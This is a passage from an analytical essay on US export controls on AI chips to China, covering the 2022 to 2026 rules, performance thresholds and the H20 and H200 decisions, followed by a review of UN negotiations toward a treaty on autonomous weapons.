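Huang has a stronger case when he argues that denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls. That shows China already wanted its own chips, but before the controls Chinese AI companies could still buy Nvidia's and had less reason to put up with worse ones. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says a long halt in H200 shipments could hasten the switch to Chinese chips. Another analyst in the article,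 Xiang Ligang, expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to persist for quite some time and says China still lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips.

Denial could therefore slow China down now and make it more self-sufficient later. How much denial helps the United States depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in the next few years, as Amodei expects, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will be too late to matter much. If it takes decades, the United States may have given up its influence over Chinese computing in return for a short delay.

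The case for selling chips is much weaker on military control. Patel asked how running a Chinese model on American chips would prevent its use in cyberattacks, and Huang said there was "no guarantee either way". Huang recommended that American and Chinese researchers discuss which uses both sides should avoid. Nvidia's customers in China would still have to do what Xi told them.

### Beijing's objections

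Chinese officials object to the controls mainly on grounds of trade and sovereignty. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to keep Chinese companies from accessing advanced chips through other countries. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called this economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said Washington had overstretched the idea of national security, was holding back China's technology industries without justification, and was interfering in business between China and third countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

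The complaint about third countries is partly fair, since the rule restricts companies in places such as Malaysia and Brazil, whose governments did not write it. But China announced similar controls on rare-earth metals in October 2025, which would have covered foreign-made products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material, and then suspended them. The official statements also do not address Washington's concern about how the PLA would use the chips.

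Another Chinese criticism, that Amodei's position is contradictory, is harder to dismiss. In another essay, published in September, Amodei predicted that strict measures could widen the American lead significantly over three to five years, but he also wrote that slowing AI down worldwide would eventually require China's cooperation. Xiang made this criticism in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). China's foreign ministry likewise called for cooperation instead of confrontation, according to *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026).

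Anthropic thinks a large lead would make talks with China more productive, because the United States would have more to bargain with. That may be true if Washington is willing to trade away some of the lead, but China has little reason to sign an agreement that only freezes the gap.

### Is a government that represses its own people a danger to others?

Amodei moves quickly from how China governs itself to what it might do abroad. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the American left-wing magazine Current Affairs, attacks that inference. It argues that authoritarianism concerns a country's internal politics, and that Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. It says foreigners should ask instead whether a country is aggressive. By that test it considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing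 the Vietnam War, the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland. It blames nationalism for Amodei's failure to see this, and points out that he makes money from the race he recommends.

Amodei's January essay already answers much of this. He writes that he has no hostility towards China and singles it out because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks permanent repression would be terrible even if it stopped at China's borders, and notes that Beijing sells surveillance technology to other autocracies. More importantly, he argues that if one country's military alone controlled powerful AI, everyone else would be like mice at war with humans. A government's peaceful record would then be little comfort, because its leaders could change their minds and nobody could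 stop them.

This answers the magazine's objection, but the danger Amodei describes comes from overwhelming power with few checks on it, and it would exist whichever country had that power. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to justify denying technology to the United States, whose president can order a nuclear strike alone. To favour one side, Amodei has to show that democratic checks would hold. The American checks are stronger than any known in Beijing, but on war and military AI they have worked too slowly and unevenly to show that they would hold. Neither Amodei nor the magazine provides much evidence on whether rulers with fewer checks start more wars.

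Past aggression is also an imperfect guide. Current Affairs does not mention Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has refused to rule out taking by force. Russia represses its own people and is at war with its neighbour, so it would fail either test.

The magazine's other main objection concerns the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look to another like preparations for attack, and the second country arms in response. Amodei's own writing shows how this could happen. He wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and hopes for a coalition strong enough to contain them. He offers Beijing a way out if it joins that coalition, which would mean giving up AI-powered repression. China's leaders would probably take that as a demand to loosen their hold on power, and would have good reason to see the chip controls as part of the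 same effort.

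## How United States chip export controls work and how they have changed

The United States and its allies restricted computer exports to their rivals long before AI chips existed. In 1949 they formed the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, which decided which goods its members could sell to the Soviet Union and its satellites and could block a member's sale. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, judge that it had a real effect, citing the very poor state of Soviet-bloc technology when the bloc collapsed, though central planning probably contributed too. CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to target. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary and cannot block a member's sale.

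In the 1990s the United States also required a licence to export any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit was 195 in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. For civilian buyers in China and Russia it rose to 7,000 in 1996 and, after several more increases, to 190,000 in 2002. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS and would have needed a licence under the 1992 limit. Buyers could get around the limit by linking slower computers together, and a congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing so.

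### The October 2022 rule

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in key technologies, and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. Three weeks later the Commerce Department limited exports of AI chips to China, and for more than three years it did not relax those limits as chips improved.

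The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, gave its reasons in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", and of its autonomous military systems, such as those for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. It also cited nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Command-support software was therefore a target from the start. Amodei shares the bureau's worry about what the PLA could do with the chips, but he also worries about how few people would command the resulting systems.

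An American company that wants to sell a chip to China first checks it against a control list. If the chip is on the list, the company must apply for a licence, and under the 2022 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse, largely regardless of who the buyer was. Earlier controls had often depended on whether the seller knew of a military use, but China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, and the bureau argued that sellers could no longer tell the two apart.

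The rule also covers goods that never enter the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, American law applies to a chip made abroad if the chip is the product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory that is itself such a product. Almost every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so TSMC in Taiwan needs American permission to make a listed chip for a customer in China, even if a Chinese engineer designed it.

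The bureau put the main chip controls into effect within two weeks and took public comments afterwards. In August, it had already sent letters to the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD restricting some of their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). When companies complained about the haste, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

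### How the rules rate a chip

The main number in the rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It can perform about half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from getting a higher TPP just because it uses shorter numbers. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for cases where the chip can skip half the calculations, but that figure isn't used to calculate TPP under the rules.

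In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests. For Chinese customers, Nvidia produced the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a slower connection, and later the H800, an H100 modified in the same way. Both were legal to sell. The slower connection made it somewhat harder to use thousands of chips together, as training a large model requires, but engineers could partly compensate in software.

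### The 2023 changes and the H20

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence whatever its connection speed. The bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and packed them side by side. Each small chip would have had a lower TPP than the original but about the same performance density.

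A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 now counted as a top-level chip. Below that level, the bureau created a middle category for chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. To sell a chip in this category to China without a licence, a company had to notify the government and wait 25 days for any objection.

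Nvidia designed the H20 to stay out of both categories. It used the H100's silicon, which measures 814 square millimetres, and disabled much of its calculating power. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, just under 3.2. Neither measure includes memory, and the H20 can read its memory faster than the original H100. A trained model's response speed often depends more on memory than on calculation, so the H20 was good for running chatbots or command-support software even though it was poor for training.

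The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also widened the rules' geographic reach. Chinese companies had been able to buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, so the new version applied the controls according to where a buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries in the expanded licensing area, including much of the Middle East. The area also included Russia, where sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had already cut off legal sales.

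### A worldwide rule, and the reversals of 2025

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country. Buyers in 18 close allies had fairly easy access, while most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could import. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

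Days before companies had to comply with the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule by May 15, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The older controls on China stayed in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere "risks violating" American law, and that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military use. It offered no replacement for the worldwide rule until November 2026.

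American policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Lawyers questioned that arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids licence fees. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. The published thresholds stayed the same throughout, because the bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter without changing the regulations.

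On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25%. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. That is more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. The H200 also has faster memory than the H100 or the H20.

A rule in January 2026 put this decision into the regulations. The bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That range includes the H200 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. The seller must also show that American customers have enough chips, and it cannot send China more than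 half the volume it sells at home. Bringing the chips to the United States for testing also let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff when they arrive from Taiwan.

The bureau has issued licences since the spring, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia has nonetheless stopped shipping the H200. A licence only permits a sale, and both governments can still discourage it.

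The January rule is hard to reconcile with the reasons given in 2022. An H200 is as useful for military planning as an H100, which Washington had spent three years trying to keep out of China. The rule's conditions forbid military use, but the bureau originally argued that sellers could not separate China's military customers from its civilian ones. The change fits better with Huang's case for selling.

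### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

By 2026 a Chinese company could rent top-level chips that it could not freely buy. The 2023 rule barred exports of chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether that included chips a Chinese company used over the internet. The bureau's older guidance treated supplying computing power as a service that needed no licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Chinese customers used some of those chips remotely, and smugglers probably diverted others.

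The bureau released a rule against this on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a figure of about 750 H100s or H200s from the technology news site TechCrunch. The restricted countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

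A data centre with 758 H100s is small by current standards, but it can still train a useful model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 758 H100s would need about five months for the same work. The bureau adds up the power of "linked" data centres that share their work. A company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, as long as it did not split a job between them.

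A data-centre operator that legally imported its chips years ago can still need a licence if it starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company, because the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that suppliers must therefore check, and have records showing, that the data centre knows who owns its customers, including owners several steps removed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a violation. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the bureau will judge applications case by case.

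The main exemption covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. A system that generates anything new does not qualify.

The same rule requires a licence to send listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The bureau also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the checks on chip factories. These factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer comes from a country of concern.

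Some of this may not be legal. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law, and the bureau went ahead without it. Its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

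The bureau also says some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, particularly those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. A court might ask why the bureau needed a new rule, or a new law, for something it says was already banned.

### Chipmaking machines and the allies

The 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, because a country that cannot buy chips can try to make them. It required a licence to supply American equipment to Chinese factories making chips above certain technical levels, which for processors meant the generation the industry calls 16 or 14 nanometres, or anything finer. The name once described the size of a chip's smallest features, but a lower number now means a newer and denser design. American citizens also needed permission to help such factories,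 and American engineers left several Chinese plants within days.

The United States cannot control this equipment alone. The most important machines are scanners made by the Dutch company ASML, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The best scanners use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019, when, under American pressure, it declined to renew a licence. But ASML also sells older scanners that use deep ultraviolet light. Factories can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing each layer in several passes, though this is slower and spoils more chips.

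In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to adopt some of the US restrictions on exports of chipmaking equipment. In July Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, which affected companies such as Tokyo Electron, whose machines coat and etch the silicon. In September the Dutch began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet scanners. Neither government named China in its rules, although both were plainly responding to American concerns about it. In October the United States extended its own list of controlled equipment, apparently to match theirs.

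In December 2024 the bureau went further by restricting more machines, adding 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers and, for the first time, controlling sales of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes the aim as weakening China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI. The bureau also claimed authority over many foreign-made machines that contain American technology, but exempted those from Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. The exemption kept the allies' cooperation but left some differences between the three systems. For example, Dutch and Japanese engineers could often keep servicing machines in factories that Americans had to leave.

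The United States has leverage over the Netherlands and Japan because their chipmaking machines contain American parts. ASML's light sources, for example, come from a factory in San Diego. But Dutch and Japanese companies lose sales whenever their governments agree to a new restriction, and ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. CoCom, the Cold War export-control body, at least had a common list and regular meetings where members could argue over these losses.

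### The bills before Congress

Three bills would write parts of this system into law, making those parts harder for a president to reverse. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026 to attach the bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the package, and the White House could still press for changes. However, Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

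The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older, so the ban would not stop the sales Trump approved. In January, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for an earlier version that would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The bill now also covers remote access, which might give the November rule the legal basis it may lack.

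The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines. It would have American officials negotiate for a set period with the main allies, including the Dutch and Japanese governments, and then direct the administration to impose controls on foreign companies whatever those governments decide. Its sponsors originally wanted to ban companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current text would instead require those companies to get American permission, an important concession because scanners need constant maintenance.

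The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or keep an inventory of them. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly unworkable. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some of its cloud-computing customers outside the United States to install software that can report where its chips are. The software could help inspectors find a stolen or smuggled chip, but a chip's location does not show who is using it over the internet or for what purpose.

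## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict every country that joined it, whereas export controls leave the government that imposes them free to build whatever weapons it likes. By August 2026, 130 countries, about two-thirds of the world's total, had come out in favour of legally binding rules, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that has campaigned for such rules since 2013. Its main allies are António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war and presses armies to obey the laws of war. Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

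### Why supporters want new law

The laws of war put duties on people. Before an attack, a commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take practical steps to reduce that harm. A commander who deliberately attacks civilians can go to prison.

Supporters of a treaty fear that sometimes nobody could be punished for what an autonomous weapon does. Suppose a drone mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher and kills the family riding on it. The commander did not intend to hit a tractor, the programmer did not know the farm existed, and a court cannot try a drone. Campaigners therefore want a treaty to state that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed a line to that effect in the draft that diplomats were then discussing.

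Existing law deals with part of the problem. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use, and some courts could convict a commander who recklessly launched a drone without knowing what it might hit. But prosecutors would have to show what the commander should have known. That would be easier to prove under a treaty that set out what armies must test and what an operator must understand before launch.

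The argument about unpredictable weapons is stronger. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Without that knowledge, a commander can't judge whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops and a protected object once it goes back to carrying passengers. A tank remains a military target, so the ICRC sees much less risk in a weapon that attacks only tanks, warships or military radars.

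People are the hardest targets to judge. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, becomes protected at that moment, and an autonomous weapon would have to detect the change. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that police forces might use them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. This warning relates to Amodei's fear of a ruler who no longer needs many helpers.

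Supporters also argue that these weapons make war more likely. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with autonomous weapons on guard. A drone mistakes a ship's turn for an attack and fires, the other side's weapons return fire within seconds, and both governments learn of the fighting only afterwards. Leaders might also start wars more readily if they had fewer soldiers to lose. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the UN General Assembly in 2024 listed miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict and an arms race among the dangers. This part of the case is a prediction, since no known war has begun this way.

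Autonomous weapons are also fairly cheap to make and could multiply quickly, as campaigners warn in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The UN human rights office worries that armed groups and criminal gangs will get them. A gang would ignore a treaty, but the treaty would leave it fewer factories and arsenals to buy or steal from. Restricting supply this way would help less than it does with missiles, because a group that has ordinary drones may need only a copy of the software.

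### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons, within limits on what the weapons attack, for how long, over how large an area and on what scale. Armies would also have to keep these weapons away from civilians and have a person ready to intervene and switch them off.

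Diplomats have already drafted some of the language. The July 2026 draft barred autonomous weapons whose effects, in the ICRC's summary, "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). It also required armies to test autonomous weapons in realistic and changing conditions and to make sure the weapons found, chose and attacked targets reliably.

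The draft contained no ban on weapons that target people, so the ICRC proposed one. It would forbid states to develop or use weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty against landmines. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the pattern a weapon's sensors look for, such as the shape and heat of a human body.

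For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wanted to restore a rule from earlier drafts that their use be "restricted to military objectives by nature". Israel's Harpy, which attacks enemy radars, would probably stay legal if its users limited where and how long it flew, but a drone that searched for infantry would not.

Like the British and NATO standards, none of this wording specifies which human must exercise control.

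### The talks since 2014

Most negotiations have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of binding rules want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Diplomats held informal meetings on the subject in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can join.

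In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) highlights their agreement that "human responsibility" for decisions to use weapons "must be retained". The principles banned nothing and created no new legal duties.

The parties hold a review conference about every five years. At the sixth, in December 2021, they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). The ICRC (2021) called this a missed opportunity. Two years later the parties gave the group the more definite job of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This meant the group would write down what an agreement might contain without deciding whether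 it would be binding.

Supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a non-binding resolution. In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to finish a treaty by 2026. A few weeks later the Assembly's First Committee, where every member state has a vote on disarmament matters, asked Guterres for a report on the weapons. The vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly approved the request that December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions.

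In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch says the resolution stopped short of ordering treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them. In 2025, 156 states voted for the next resolution in committee (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). It asked the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly).

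On October 29, 2026, the committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, which called only for a report.

China abstained but says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are right. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that this ambiguity is calculated. It has few drawbacks for China while the United States and Russia are blocking a treaty anyway.

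### The text of September 2026

The expert group met formally for 30 days over three years and agreed on its set of elements on the night of September 4, 2026. Its definition covers any weapon, or set of weapons, and the other technology "operating together" with it. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An earlier provisional version, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covered systems that could "identify and/or select" a target before engaging it, so the final wording is narrower in requiring both.

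In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a whole class, such as any tank in an area, but not one sent against a particular formation that officers have picked out. This distinction is close to the Pentagon's, and is also hard to apply to a swarm that arrives to find the chosen formation scattered.

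According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the agreed text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on late cuts, which removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to making weapons predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In den Bosch said users must still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement preserves some of the idea of predictability, but not the reliability standard the ICRC had called essential.

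Another cut narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the laws of war, which apply only in armed conflict. What police may do to a crowd is governed by human rights law, so a protocol built on this text might restrict an army's use of drones abroad without restricting the use of the same drones against crowds at home.

States also disagree about how much the text adds to existing law. Turkey joined the consensus after stating that every "must" in several key paragraphs reflects only states' existing obligations. It also said that control does not mean constant direct human control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It still wanted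 to negotiate on what was left.

Forty-two states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

### What the parties agreed in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026 with a video message from Guterres, who asked governments to act against "these merciless weapons" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. The ICRC and the campaigners wanted the negotiations finished within a year. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding document.

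The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. A group of governmental experts will "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

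The verb in the CCW mandate matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's experts might produce a protocol, a political declaration or a set of recommended practices, and the parties have not promised to adopt any of them. The mandate also does not ban any weapon while the work goes on.

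The new mandate improves on the 2021 one, which used the same verb but asked only for "possible measures". The United States and Russia have now accepted that the group should write an instrument of some kind. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding agreement was still open. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Binding rules are unlikely before 2029 even if everything goes well, because the parties would have to adopt a protocol after the experts finish, and 20 states would then have to accept it before it took effect.

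The United States and Russia led the opposition to anything stronger. Washington prefers national guidelines, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports, and Moscow says it has seen no convincing reason for new restrictions. Activists mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. India had asked in September for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology.

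### How one country can block a protocol

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes if nobody objects, so any one of the 128 delegations can stop it. The rule also helps reluctant countries shape texts they don't block. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records the expert group's understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore discuss a paragraph for three years and still demand its removal on the last night of talks, when the others had to choose between a weaker text and none.

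Supporters of treaties accept the consensus rule because it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and it has sometimes worked. In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and China, Russia and the United States all joined the ban. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas all three countries are spending heavily on autonomous drones.

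The convention also has a procedure for starting negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the secretary-general must call a conference open to every state. A majority is currently 65 parties, and 70 already say they want negotiations. Panama raised the idea in September. However, Article 8 says the conference must adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia or the United States could attend and argue that it still had a veto. Some of the 70 might also hesitate to force a vote. South Africa, for example, wants negotiations but has warned against moving them outside the convention.

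### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a landmine ban faced the same obstacle in 1996, when a CCW conference tightened the rules on mines but did not prohibit them. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa in December 1997. About 160 countries belong to the treaty, but it does not bind China, Russia or the United States, which never joined.

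The ban still had effects beyond its members. Open trade in anti-personnel mines nearly ended, and American presidents of both parties restricted the use of these mines at various times. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly discourage exports of the weapons and make some companies reluctant to build them. It could also put pressure on the United States, because allies that had joined could not help with attacks the treaty banned.

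Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have withdrawn from the mine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They had accepted the ban when an attack seemed unlikely, but came to think they might need the mines. Such governments would be reluctant to give up autonomous drones while Russia kept its own, especially since drones are far more useful than mines to most armies and outsiders would find it hard to check what software a drone was running.

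A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could therefore have stronger terms than anything the CCW produces, and it might slowly change what governments consider acceptable. But for the foreseeable future it would not restrain China, Russia or the United States in a war with one another.

### Software that recommends targets

Even a strong protocol might not cover the software that armies already use most. Stop Killer Robots points to reports linking military AI to serious civilian harm in Gaza and Iran. Much of that AI is command-support software such as Lavender and Maven. The talks have mostly left it out because the CCW is a convention about weapons, and the definition used in the talks covers only machines that can attack "without intervention by a human being".

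There are probably political reasons too. The same software may both plan supply convoys and rank targets, so a rule on it would affect much of an army's ordinary work. Many more countries use it than own advanced autonomous weapons. Diplomats who struggled for 12 years to agree on autonomous weapons alone had little reason to widen the talks.

The new definition may cover some of this software anyway. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", which meant a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station did not count, for example, because a missile battery can fire without one. The final text requires only components "operating together", and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this could bring in sensors and analysis software that merely help a weapon find its target. Armies might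 then have to review such software for legality, as a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. In den Bosch said the new phrase means the same as the old one.

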